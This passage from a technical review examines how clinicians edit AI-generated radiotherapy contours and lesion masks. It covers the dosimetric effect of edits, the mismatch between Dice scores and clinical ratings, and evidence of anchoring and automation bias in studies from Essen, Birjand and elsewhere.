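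In *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation*, Alzahrani, Henry and colleagues (2024) placed contours from several models on the dose distributions of patients treated for brain tumours in Leeds. In one brainstem, a contour that departed from the reference where the dose changed steeply altered the brainstem dose by 4.11 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose), while another that departed from it in a more even region altered the dose by 0.38 Gy. Among the MRI models, even the brainstem contours with clinically significant dose errors had a Dice of at least 0.89. Across all organs, Dice correlated only weakly with the change in dose (−0.30 to −0.40), although this is a rough estimate because each model had at most ten test patients.

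In the Norwegian study, a large geometric error had a small effect on dose. Søbstad and colleagues compared AI contours of 20 head and neck cancer patients with a reference that one dosimetrist drew and others corrected. For the left parotid, a salivary gland, the largest gap averaged 14.6 mm, probably because both the software and the staff were inconsistent about the gland's small front lobe. The mean dose to the gland differed by only about 0.5 Gy on average. Mean dose is the relevant quantity because it is associated with dry mouth, as *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* (2026) explains. Organs such as the spinal cord have limits on their maximum dose instead, so a very small missing piece can matter if it lies where the dose is high.

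The benefit of editing also depends on how close the organ's dose is to its limit. Alzahrani and colleagues call the gap between the two the headroom. For organs with strict limits, they counted an error as clinically significant if it exceeded half the average headroom. For the brainstem, in the patients used to test the MRI models, that threshold was 0.54 Gy when the prescribed dose was 60 Gy and 6.60 Gy when it was 54 Gy, so a 1 Gy error would be significant only at the higher prescribed dose. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites a simpler tolerance that accepts differences below 1 Gy in dose and 1% in organ volume, but does not account for headroom.

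Most of these studies keep the treatment plan fixed and read the dose from it with two contours. Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, did this for 120 patients with tumours from the head to the pelvis at a Japanese cancer centre. For 88.1% of the structures, the dose and volume values stayed within 5%. Of the breaches of dose limits, 73.7% appeared with both contours, 24.6% only with the AI contour and 1.7% only with the manual one. Tozuka and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 34 men with prostate cancer. Replacing the manual contour with the AI one produced an apparent breach for five bladders and seven rectums. It hid only the one rectal breach mentioned earlier, where the AI had left out the part of the rectum next to the target.

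The planners had shaped the dose around the manual contours, so almost any other contour was likely to look worse. The comparison therefore does not show that AI contours mostly cause false alarms. In practice, the planner would shape the dose around the AI contour. If that contour leaves out part of the rectum, the plan will not be designed to spare the missing part, and the dose report will not show the problem.

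Making a new plan for each contour tests this more directly. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025) compared automatic plans based on edited and unedited organ contours and found no difference in target coverage or organ dose. Editing the organs took junior doctors about ten minutes and probably gained little for many of these patients. It could still be essential for an occasional patient, which an average might not show.

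Norwegian data also suggest that editing brings modest gains. The brainstem's maximum dose differed from the reference by an average of 2.99 Gy with unedited AI contours, 2.71 Gy with edited ones and 2.45 Gy with contours dosimetrists drew by hand. This difference varied most from one person and patient to the next with the hand-drawn contours, where the standard deviation was 3.89 Gy, compared with 3.12 Gy for the unedited contours and 2.76 Gy for the edited ones. Editing made the doses somewhat more consistent but reduced the average difference by less than a tenth.

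Target volumes deserve a lower threshold for editing than most organs, because the prescribed dose follows their edges. If a contour leaves out part of the tumour, that part may receive too little dose, and such cold spots can largely determine the effect of the whole treatment, according to *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026). Geometry also seems to predict dose somewhat better for targets. In *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* (2025), the absolute correlation between Dice and the change in how closely the dose fitted the target was 0.63.

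An oversized target is also a problem because it brings more healthy tissue into the high-dose region. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) simulated treatment plans based on different physicians' targets after prostate surgery. The choice of physician significantly changed the dose to nearby organs, but every dose stayed within the limits. An edit that only replaces one physician's style with another's can therefore change the dose measurably and still not be worth making.

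### Judging the dose effect by eye

Reviewers usually have to estimate the benefit of an edit before there is a treatment plan. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested how well they can do this in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists predicted whether each of 54 altered target contours, from 14 patients with glioblastoma (a brain tumour), would make the dose to nearby organs better, worse or no different. The researchers then compared these predictions with actual treatment plans.

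The experts called 46% of the harmless changes "worse". None of them called any change "better", although four changes were better. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the rule, these experts overestimated b, which would lead them to make edits that are not worth making. The test covered one type of tumour and only the effect on organs, so it does not show that they would misjudge whether the tumour itself gets enough dose.

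Software may do better at this task. In *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (2024), Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues trained a network to predict the dose distribution from the contours. It was more accurate than three oncologists at estimating which of 54 contour variants would worsen the dose. A later tool from the same group ranked contours by their dose effect better than three of four experts did, according to Kamath's *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections*.

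*A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction* (2025) describes another method, in which software enlarges and shrinks each brain organ's contour by a typical error and calculates how much the predicted dose changes. If neither version changes the dose much, the organ's exact boundary hardly matters.

In an abstract in the same ESTRO book, Van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues simulated 6,902 individual local corrections to AI contours in 61 head and neck cancer patients. Of these corrections, 16.4% changed the organ's mean dose by less than 0.01 Gy. A model using the original dose, the size of the edit and its distance from the target distinguished these corrections well from the rest. But 0.01 Gy is a hundredth of the tolerance that Baroudi and colleagues cite, so many of the other 83.6% may also make no practical difference.

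### Acceptability ratings and Dice cut-offs

Researchers often ask clinicians to rate AI contours on a scale from "usable as it is" to "needs redrawing". The results are hard to compare because the middle grades mean different things.

| | What the grades depend on | Contours in the better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Endo and colleagues | Slices to edit; up to three is minor | 76.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Editing time; under one minute is subtle | 86.3% |
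| Meixner and colleagues | Size of the correction, judged by one oncologist | 64% to 78%, depending on the product |
| Tozuka and colleagues | Only contours that need redrawing, or that miss the organ, are unacceptable | 69% to 100%, depending on the organ |

The first two scales mostly measure c, the cost of the edit, and give little information about b. Tozuka and colleagues' ratings also emphasise c. Reviewers passed some oesophagus contours that stopped several slices too early, because adding slices is easy, but failed contours with ragged edges, because every slice needed work. If the missing slices lay beside a tumour, accepting the easily fixed contour would be more dangerous than accepting the ragged one.

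Ratings and geometric measures therefore often disagree. Of the 433 contours that Endo and colleagues' oncologists put in the top two grades, only 56.4% had a Dice above 0.8. On head scans, the spinal cord contours had an average rating of 3.9 out of 4 but a Dice of only 0.3 to 0.6, probably because the researchers had not trimmed the AI contours to the hospital's start and end slices. In Tozuka and colleagues' study, by contrast, 86% of aortas had a Dice above 0.8, yet 31% failed the visual review.

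Chen and colleagues compared oncologists' ratings of AI contours with Dice and the Hausdorff distance for 14 structures. Only four of the 28 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the strongest was 0.42. The jawbone was rated slightly higher than the brainstem (3.58 versus 3.46 out of 5), although its average Dice was much lower (0.41 versus 0.87). The oncologists were probably stricter about the brainstem because damage to it is more serious. The same oncologist drew the reference, rated the AI contour and edited it, so the ratings may partly reflect personal preference.

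Ratings do partly reflect differences in dose. *Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target* (2024) grouped head and neck contours by how much amendment they needed. Contours that needed large amendments differed more in dose from the manual contours than the others did. Those that needed slight amendments differed about as little as those that needed none, with medians below 5% of the prescribed dose in both groups. This suggests that many slight amendments do not affect treatment, although 5% of a 70 Gy prescription is still 3.5 Gy.

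Some researchers try to replace ratings with a Dice cut-off. Meixner and colleagues found that cut-offs of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.82 for the three products best separated contours needing no or minor corrections from the rest. These values apply to one large volume that combined the breast or chest wall with all the lymph node regions and a 5 mm margin. The individual lymph node regions in the same patients had median Dice scores between 0.37 and 0.75, so the cut-offs would reject nearly all of them. Each value also comes from the same 50 patients and one oncologist's ratings, so other clinics may find different ones.

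Clinicians cannot use a Dice cut-off to decide whether a new patient's contour needs an edit, because calculating Dice requires a reference contour, which a new patient does not have. A clinic can use a cut-off to compare products on old cases.

### Lesion masks

When a model misses a lesion or marks one that isn't there, the reviewer has to decide whether the lesion is real, and p becomes the chance that the reviewer is right. The stakes also differ, because a missed brain metastasis may go untreated and a false one may lead to unnecessary treatment.

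Suppose that leaving out a real lesion does 20 units of harm, marking a false one does 5, and the effort of changing the mask counts as 1. Adding a possible lesion is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds (1 + 5) ÷ (20 + 5), or 24%. Deleting a lesion that the model has marked avoids 5 units of harm if the lesion is false but causes 20 if it is real, so the reviewer should be more than (1 + 20) ÷ (5 + 20), or 84%, sure that it is false. Under these assumptions, reviewers should be much more certain before deleting a lesion than before adding one.

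The numbers differ for other diseases. If a false lesion does as much harm as a missed one (20 units each), as it may in early multiple sclerosis, adding and deleting both require about 53% confidence. For doubtful lesions, looking at another MRI sequence or asking a colleague may be more useful than any edit, because either can move p well away from the threshold.

Deciding whether to move a lesion's edge is more like deciding whether to edit an organ's outline, but experts disagree widely about some lesions. *Clinical Impact of Contouring Variability for Prostate Cancer Tumor Boost* (2024) follows up a study in which radiation oncologists' contours of prostate tumours on MRI varied greatly. These tumours receive an extra dose of radiation, so a good or bad edit can affect treatment. An oncologist who is unsure of the edge may gain more from asking a radiologist than from redrawing it alone.

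In diagnostic radiology, an edge error matters mainly for its effect on measurements. If the mask of a spherical lesion 20 mm across extends 1 mm too far in every direction, its volume is 33% too high. That may or may not affect a decision based on a single measurement. When doctors compare two scans to see whether treatment is working, it also matters whether the error is the same on both.

Suppose a lesion measures 20 mm across on two scans, and the model draws its edge 1 mm too far out on every side both times. Both masks measure 22 mm across, so the comparison correctly shows no change. If a reviewer corrects only the second mask, the lesion appears to have lost 25% of its volume. The edit makes that mask accurate but creates a false response to treatment. The reviewer should correct both masks or leave both alone.

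A consistent error distorts the measured change less than an inconsistent one, even when the lesion really shrinks. If a spherical lesion's diameter falls from 20 to 16 mm, its true volume falls by 49%, and masks that extend 1 mm too far on every side in both scans show a fall of 45%. The two scans also need the same contrast phase and display setting.

Small edge errors matter less where doctors classify response by broad categories. Under RECIST, the standard criteria for solid tumours, the sum of the measured diameters must grow by at least 20% and at least 5 mm to count as progression. A clear new lesion counts as progression by itself. For a reviewer using these criteria, checking for missed and false lesions is usually a better use of time than adjusting edges, unless a measurement is close to a threshold.

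## Finding and fully correcting the model's errors

Three recent radiotherapy studies measured under-correction, and each used a reference that did not come from the reviewers' own edits.

### The Essen bladder study

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* reports a crossover study at University Hospital Essen. Software carried over bladder cancer patients' targets from an earlier scan, and 13 physicians corrected the same targets from different starting contours. If they had corrected every error fully, the starting contour would not have affected the final one.

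The researchers screened 213 treatment sessions for places where two registration algorithms disagreed. A registration algorithm warps one scan to fit another and moves the contours with it. Both algorithms used AI-drawn bladder and rectum contours, and one also compared the brightness of the two scans. The researchers chose 13 patches of target surface where the two results were more than 5 mm apart. Each patch was close to a landmark, such as the pubic bone, so they could line up the scans there and copy the approved contour across as the reference.

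The 13 patches belonged to ten targets. Over three sessions, each physician corrected every target three times, once from each algorithm's contour and once from a plain copy of the earlier contour. They did not know which method had produced each contour. Each session was limited to 100 minutes, or ten minutes per target, about as long as contour review took in the Amsterdam clinic.

The researchers made 169 comparisons between the two algorithms, one for each physician and patch. In 151 of them (89%), the boundary that started further from the reference also ended further from it. Full correction would have produced about half. This count does not show how much error remained, because a boundary that improves from 10 mm off to 1 mm off still ends up worse than one that improves from 3 mm to 0.5 mm. The researchers therefore also fitted a line to the distances before and after correction:

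Error after correction = 0.70 × error before correction

| | Share of the error left | Left from a 10 mm error |
|---|---|---|
| Best physician | 43% | 4.3 mm |
| Average | 70% | 7.0 mm |
| Worst physician | 103% | 10.3 mm |
| Consensus of all 13 physicians | 62% | 6.2 mm |

The margin of error on the worst physician's figure includes 100%, so this physician left the errors more or less as they were. Individual corrections also varied around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 2 mm.

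The physicians responded to the errors. In 119 of the 169 comparisons, they moved the boundary further when they started from the worse contour, but they usually stopped too soon, which is consistent with anchoring.

Combining the physicians' corrections into one consensus contour helped little, because most physicians had stopped short on the same side of the correct boundary. A second reviewer may still help by correcting the first reviewer's result. If the second reviewer also removed 30% of the remaining error, a 10 mm error would shrink to 7 mm after the first review and 4.9 mm after the second. The Essen team did not test this, and a second reviewer might trust a contour more once a colleague had approved it.

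The 70% figure applies to patches the researchers chose for their large disagreements. Over the rest of the target surface, the two algorithms' contours typically lay only 1.8 mm apart. The researchers had no reference there, but they could measure whether correction brought the two contours together. About 75% of the typical gap, or 1.4 mm, remained after correction. The errors came from registration, so the percentage may differ for a neural network that contours the scan directly. All the physicians worked at one hospital, and no patient's treatment depended on their corrections.

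Some of the remaining errors could affect treatment. The researchers calculated the dose to the pieces of the target missed by the algorithm with the largest errors. They used a measure that gives most weight to the parts of each piece that receive the lowest dose. With a planning margin of 3 mm, 38% of the pieces fell below the 95% dose level before correction, and 23% did after correction, using the physicians' consensus contour. Wider margins of 5 mm and 7 mm reduced this to 15% and 8%.

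These pieces were small, with a median size of 1.4% of the target. If the errors fell in different places at each session, their effects would partly even out over the course of treatment. That may not have happened in these patients, whose bladders tended to keep filling between the two scans. The Essen team concludes that the planning margin should allow for errors that reviewers leave in place. A wider margin delivers more dose to healthy tissue.

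### Seeded errors

Another way to measure under-correction is to add errors to contours deliberately and see whether reviewers remove them. Constantinou and colleagues did this with their OSAIRIS tool in an exercise they called "Mystery Shopping". Clinicians removed 81% of the added errors in prostate contours and 72% in head and neck contours. The researchers concluded that the clinicians were anchored to the AI contours, apparently more for some structures than others.

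These results look better than the Essen ones, but the studies used different measures. Constantinou and colleagues reported the share of errors that clinicians removed, while the Essen team measured how much of each distance remained. If a reviewer moved every wrong boundary 30% of the way toward the correct position, the share of errors removed could be high or low, depending on how much improvement counts as removal. OSAIRIS also contours organs at risk, which usually have clearer edges than the Essen targets.

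Even a detection rate of 72% can leave errors in many patients. Suppose 5% of organ contours contain an error that matters, and reviewers remove 72% of these errors. Then 1.4% of contours would still contain such an error. In a head and neck case with 20 organs, the chance of at least one remaining error would be about 25%, assuming errors occur independently.

The same tool saved an average of 30 minutes per head and neck case and 5 minutes per prostate case. Clinicians could spend a few of those 30 minutes checking the organs nearest the target more carefully and still keep most of the time saved.

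A department can run a similar test. An expert first checks and corrects a set of contours. Someone then adds errors to some of them, using the kinds of errors the model really makes, such as missing slices at the top of an organ or a leak into its neighbour, and leaves the rest unchanged. Reviewers edit the whole set without knowing which contours contain errors. The unchanged contours show whether reviewers also alter masks that were right. Because the researchers know what they altered, they can measure how many errors each reviewer found and how far the reviewer moved each boundary. If the test uses current patients, someone must restore the correct contours before planning.

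Small tests can be falsely reassuring. A reviewer who finds all ten seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If the reviewer finds 30 out of 30, that limit falls to about 10%. Reviewers may also look harder than usual if they know about the test or notice that errors have become more common.

### The Birjand prostate study

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-drawn contours with AI contours edited by the same clinicians. Two oncologists in Birjand, Iran, each with more than ten years' experience, drew contours by hand on the scans of 15 men with early prostate cancer. They did this twice, at least two weeks apart. Two months later they edited a commercial AI product's contours of the same scans, again twice, without seeing their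 earlier work.

The two oncologists agreed much more closely when they started from the AI contours. For the target, the whole prostate, the Dice between their contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89, and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance fell from 15.9 to 4.7 mm. For the rectum, Dice rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Each oncologist was also more consistent when contouring the same scan twice.

The researchers then checked accuracy against a reference that a radiologist and two prostate oncologists had agreed on. They added ten patients for this comparison, bringing the total to 25.

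| Dice with the reference | Unedited AI | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited AI | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (target) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Head of right femur | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Head of left femur | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

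Both oncologists' edits made the AI's prostate contours more accurate, closing about two thirds of the gap with the contours they drew by hand. However, the second oncologist's edited contours had an average 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance of 11.8 mm, compared with 9.7 mm for the unedited AI contours and 5.4 mm for those drawn by hand. This oncologist's edits therefore improved the overall overlap but did not fix the parts of the boundary that were furthest off, and may have made some of them worse.

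The model's bladder and femur contours were about as accurate as the oncologists' own, so staying close to them did not reduce accuracy. Anchoring to the model's contours reduces accuracy only where the model is less accurate than the reviewer would have been alone.

An earlier study by Hoque and colleagues, which Darby and colleagues review, could not have shown such a loss because its analysis of agreement between two oncologists used no consensus reference. The oncologists edited contours from an older version of the same product for 20 prostate patients.

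The size of the loss is uncertain because the study included only two oncologists and one product. The oncologists also always contoured by hand first, although familiarity with the scans should have helped their later, edited contours. A bigger concern is that the article does not say whether the two oncologists on the panel were the same two who took part. If they were, the reference may reflect their personal habits and favour the contours they drew by hand.

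### Dose in the Birjand study

Arjmandi and colleagues made treatment plans from the reference contours of nine patients per oncologist, then measured the dose those plans gave to the oncologists' own contours. Their main measure was D95, the dose that at least 95% of the planning target volume receives. D95 was about 70 Gy, the prescribed dose, with the reference contours.

| Average D95 under the same plan | By hand | Edited AI |
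|---|---|---|
| First oncologist | 46.3 Gy | 59.0 Gy |
| Second oncologist | 57.2 Gy | 67.4 Gy |

The edited contours were less accurate but appeared to receive a better dose. They were too small in the middle of the prostate, so more of their volume lay inside the high-dose region. The hand-drawn contours tended to be too large there and extended beyond that region. The dose averages are unstable, and the lowest has a standard deviation of 38 Gy, so a few patients probably account for much of the difference.

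Measuring coverage this way favours small contours, because any part of the prostate that a contour omits does not enter the calculation.

When the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, all the plans met the hospital's criteria and target coverage did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about the planning process, but the same problem probably applies, because they appear to have scored each plan on the contours used to make it. To find out whether under-correction would leave tumour untreated, they would need to plan on the edited contour and measure the dose in the reference prostate.

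Errors in the rectum contour had the opposite effect. Under the fixed plan, 20.7% of the rectum in the first oncologist's edited contour received at least 65 Gy, compared with 12.9% in the reference contour. The edited contours included slightly more of the upper rectum than the reference. The 20.7% was still within the hospital's 25% limit, but in a patient closer to the limit, such an error could lead the planner to accept poorer coverage of the target to spare the rectum.

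### Missed and false lesions

A reviewer can remove false lesions from a mask by examining only the regions it highlights, but finding omitted lesions requires searching the rest of the scan without guidance from the mask. Researchers who study automation bias call accepting a false finding a commission error and overlooking an omitted one an omission error.

In the reader study *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, readers staged lymphoma on scans that show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. In the assisted reading, five scans had complete lesion masks, five had masks with false regions added, and five had masks that left out some of the disease. The false regions were healthy tissue that takes up the tracer, such as brown fat, the tonsils, and the bowel of a patient on the diabetes drug metformin. The omissions included disease in a vertebra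 and in lymph nodes in the pelvis and chest.

A radiologist prepared these masks and a more senior colleague checked them, so the researchers controlled exactly which errors the readers saw. A real model may make errors that are harder to recognise. Researchers can also use this design to compare a reviewer's rates of omission and commission errors.

There is much less direct evidence on correcting lesion masks than on correcting organ contours. *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections* describes a public collection, covering tumours as well as organs, in which radiologists reviewed and corrected 10% of the AI masks. The paper suggests that the radiologists may have overlooked false regions while concentrating on the organ of interest, such as the kidneys, and that the corrected masks lean towards the model's output, but it did not measure either effect.

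Two experiments on detection give a better idea of its possible size, although the readers did not edit masks. Both compared readers with different levels of experience.

### Experience

In the Essen study, more experienced physicians corrected moderately more of the error. Compared with physicians who had six months to two years of contouring experience, those with two to four years left about 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected, and those with more than four years left 12 points less. For a 10 mm error, that is a difference of about 1.2 to 1.3 mm. There was no sign of further improvement after four years. The Birjand oncologists had over ten years' experience and still fell short of their hand-drawn accuracy.

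*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a normal variation of the vessels as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested categories that the researchers had prepared but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

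| Evidence from other tasks | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans rated as normal, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same scans rated as normal, with a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |

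The false aneurysms had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, but wrong suggestions on mammograms badly misled even this group. This may be because a reader can examine a marked vessel and recognise it as normal, while the boundaries between categories of suspicion are less definite. If so, experience should protect reviewers better against a false lesion they can recognise than against a misplaced edge where the true edge is hard to see. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on experienced readers could have gone undetected.

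### Time pressure

None of the three contouring studies varied the time available. The closest evidence comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimates of the same images. In both rounds, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

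This task differs from contouring, but both require a judgement on a continuous scale, so a person can move part of the way towards the AI, as the experts did. When the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, their final estimate was on average 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. Their own earlier estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's in both conditions.

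In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert switched from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert move from the wrong side to the right one. The countdown did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, based on only 19 cases in each condition. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes.

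AI help still reduced the average error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Hurried reviewers may therefore gain the most from a good model and also be the most vulnerable to its mistakes.

In online adaptive radiotherapy, where slowing down has its own cost, a better response may be to check fewer things more carefully.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Some of the confidence a reviewer feels while looking at the mask may therefore come from the mask itself.

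### Do reviewers knowingly accept imperfect masks?

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain their results, but also that the oncologists may have seen the remaining differences and decided the contours were good enough. Users in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* said they had come to edit only what could matter clinically, as the British guidance advises. A reviewer who works this way will leave geometric errors in place on purpose.

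An older study in Florence appears to support this view. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* (Casati, Piffer and colleagues, 2022), oncologists contoured the pelvis by hand and also edited contours from atlas-based software. Four of them later judged 96 pairs of structures, each with their own hand-drawn contour and their own edited one. They did not know how each contour had been made or who had drawn it, and the researchers mixed in colleagues' contours to disguise the source.

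| | Hand-drawn contour acceptable | Hand-drawn contour needs correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited contour acceptable** | 81 | 8 |
| **Edited contour needs correction** | 4 | 3 |

The oncologists accepted 89 of their edited contours and 85 of their hand-drawn ones. If editing had led them to leave errors that they would otherwise reject, they should have rejected more of the edited contours. They rejected fewer, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39).

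This is weak evidence against bias. Only 12 pairs received different verdicts, and at least ten of them would have had to differ in the same direction to reach significance. Casati and colleagues note that a bias could have been too small to detect with this sample. Their software was also quite accurate, with an average Dice of 0.96 for the heads of the femurs and 0.89 for the bladder, so there were few large errors to accept.

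The test also measured whether oncologists found their own contours acceptable, not whether the contours were accurate. An oncologist who overlooks an error while editing may overlook it again while rating. In the OSAIRIS evaluation, clinicians who rated contours blind scored expert contours no higher than AI ones. Either the AI contours were as good as the expert ones, or such ratings are too coarse to show the difference.

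Deliberate acceptance alone is hard to reconcile with some findings of the other studies. The Birjand oncologists lost accuracy on the prostate, the one structure that the treatment has to cover completely. If they had been saving effort where it mattered least, they should have corrected the prostate most thoroughly. The Essen physicians had to match the target to the anatomy on the earlier scan, but they left an average of 70% of the errors uncorrected, even though the errors were often large.

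Comparing errors before and after correction can help distinguish anchoring from tolerance of small errors. A reviewer with a tolerance of 3 mm would leave a 2 mm error alone and reduce errors of 6 mm and 10 mm to about 3 mm each, so above the tolerance, the remaining error should not grow with the starting error. In Essen, larger starting errors did leave larger remaining errors, as anchoring would predict. But the researchers fitted only a straight line, which could hide the levelling-off at larger distances that a tolerance would produce.

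To leave errors deliberately, reviewers must also know which ones are harmless. The glioblastoma experts mentioned earlier judged this poorly, but they tended to edit too much, so conscious misjudgement is unlikely to explain under-correction. The evidence suggests that reviewers leave some errors on purpose, but that anchoring or automation bias accounts for a good part of the errors that remain in targets.

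### A study that could separate bias from choice

The two explanations predict different behaviour, and so do automation bias and anchoring. A study could compare them with seeded errors in three ways.

| | Deliberate acceptance | Automation bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of equal size, one beside the target and one far from it | The reviewer corrects mainly the one beside the target | The reviewer leaves similar shares of both | The reviewer leaves similar shares of both |
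| The same draft, labelled as AI or as a colleague's | The label makes no difference | The reviewer leaves more error under the AI label | The label makes no difference |
| The remaining error, shown to the reviewer afterwards | The reviewer had seen it and stands by the decision | The reviewer wants to correct it | The reviewer wants to correct it |

Real reviewers may show a mixture. They might notice an error, move the line part of the way and then decide that the rest is harmless. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest recording decisions during contouring or interviewing clinicians afterwards. Interviews alone may not be enough, because people can invent a reason for leaving an error they never noticed. It would be safer to ask reviewers, before they learn where the errors are, to mark any difference they are leaving on purpose.

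Some software already records whether a reader thought a mask needed correction. In *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans*, three readers followed metastases with AI masks and could accept each mask as perfect, accept it as passable and correct it, or dismiss it and draw their own. A reader who marks a mask with a seeded error as perfect has probably missed the error, but one who corrects only part of a passable mask may have left the rest deliberately.

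An abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) describes a study that used AI contours and their edited versions from the routine treatment of 195 head and neck patients. The study aimed to test whether differences in editing between five radiation therapists matched what each considered clinically acceptable. If a therapist leaves errors larger than their own stated tolerance, they probably did not accept those errors deliberately.

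Comparing labels would be useful because people do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that after a wrong first opinion, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. If contour reviewers behave similarly, replacing the AI draft with a colleague's would not remove the problem.

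### Judging the scan first and learning the model's failures

If seeing the draft biases reviewers towards it, forming their own view first might help them resist. None of the contouring studies tested this directly, but the Birjand study shows that a judgement made months earlier is not enough. Its oncologists had already drawn each of the 15 original patients twice by hand, and two months later they still settled closer to the AI's contours. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and neither group could see its earlier answers during the review.

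A more promising version would preserve the reviewer's own judgement during the review. Drawing the whole contour first would take too long, but a reviewer could hide the mask, mark the top and bottom slices of the organ, and then compare them with the mask. For a target, the reviewer might draw the contour on one or two slices where the edge matters most.

The case for reading the scan before viewing the mask is stronger for lesions. A radiologist who lists the lesions first searches the whole scan without the mask's influence and can then compare the list with the mask. Any listed lesion that isn't in the mask is a possible omission, and the mask may also show lesions that the radiologist missed. Making the list adds little work if the radiologist has to read the scan anyway.

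Training can also change how closely reviewers follow a model. The mammography researchers built trust by showing ten correct suggestions in a row, and a product demonstration with only good cases could have a similar effect. Showing staff the model's failures should reduce their trust in it.

A small pilot in Cyprus suggests that feedback can change behaviour quickly. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues compared AI contours with the final versions produced by four radiographers, then showed the staff the results. Over the next ten days, the average surface Dice between one radiographer's final contours and the AI's fell from 0.95 to 0.66. This radiographer was editing much more, but without an independent reference it is unclear whether the extra edits corrected errors that had previously been left in or changed good contours too.

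Feedback should therefore be specific about where the model goes wrong. In Birjand, the edited contours were consistently too small in the middle of the prostate, so the oncologists could be told to check those slices first. A general warning not to trust the software could lead them to redraw the bladder, which the model already contoured about as well as they did.

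## Avoiding edits that add nothing or do harm

Reviewers who leave some of the model's errors in place may also spend time on edits that do not help the patient. Some edits are too small or too badly placed to affect how the clinic uses the mask. Others move a wrong boundary past its correct position or make a good contour worse.

The table shows what each does to one stretch of boundary. A minus sign means the contour lies inside the reference, and a plus sign means it lies outside.

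| | Gap before | Gap after | Corrected | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless edit | −0.5 mm | 0 mm | 0.5 mm | None |
| Small overshoot | −4 mm | +1 mm | 4 mm | 1 mm |
| Large overshoot | −4 mm | +6 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm |
| Good contour made worse | 0 mm | +3 mm | None | 3 mm |

Unsigned distances do not show whether an edit overshot the correct boundary. If a contour is 4 mm off, an edit that goes 1 mm past the boundary and one that stops 1 mm short both reduce the gap to 1 mm. An overshoot of more than 4 mm leaves the contour worse than it was. A needless edit takes time and adds path length but leaves the dose or the measured volume practically unchanged, so geometry alone cannot identify it.

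The Essen physicians moved the boundary only 30% of the way to its correct place on average, so overshoot is probably uncommon when the starting error is large. It may be more common when the error is small, because individual corrections varied by about 2 mm, enough to carry a boundary past its correct place if it was only 1 mm off.

### Does editing improve on the model?

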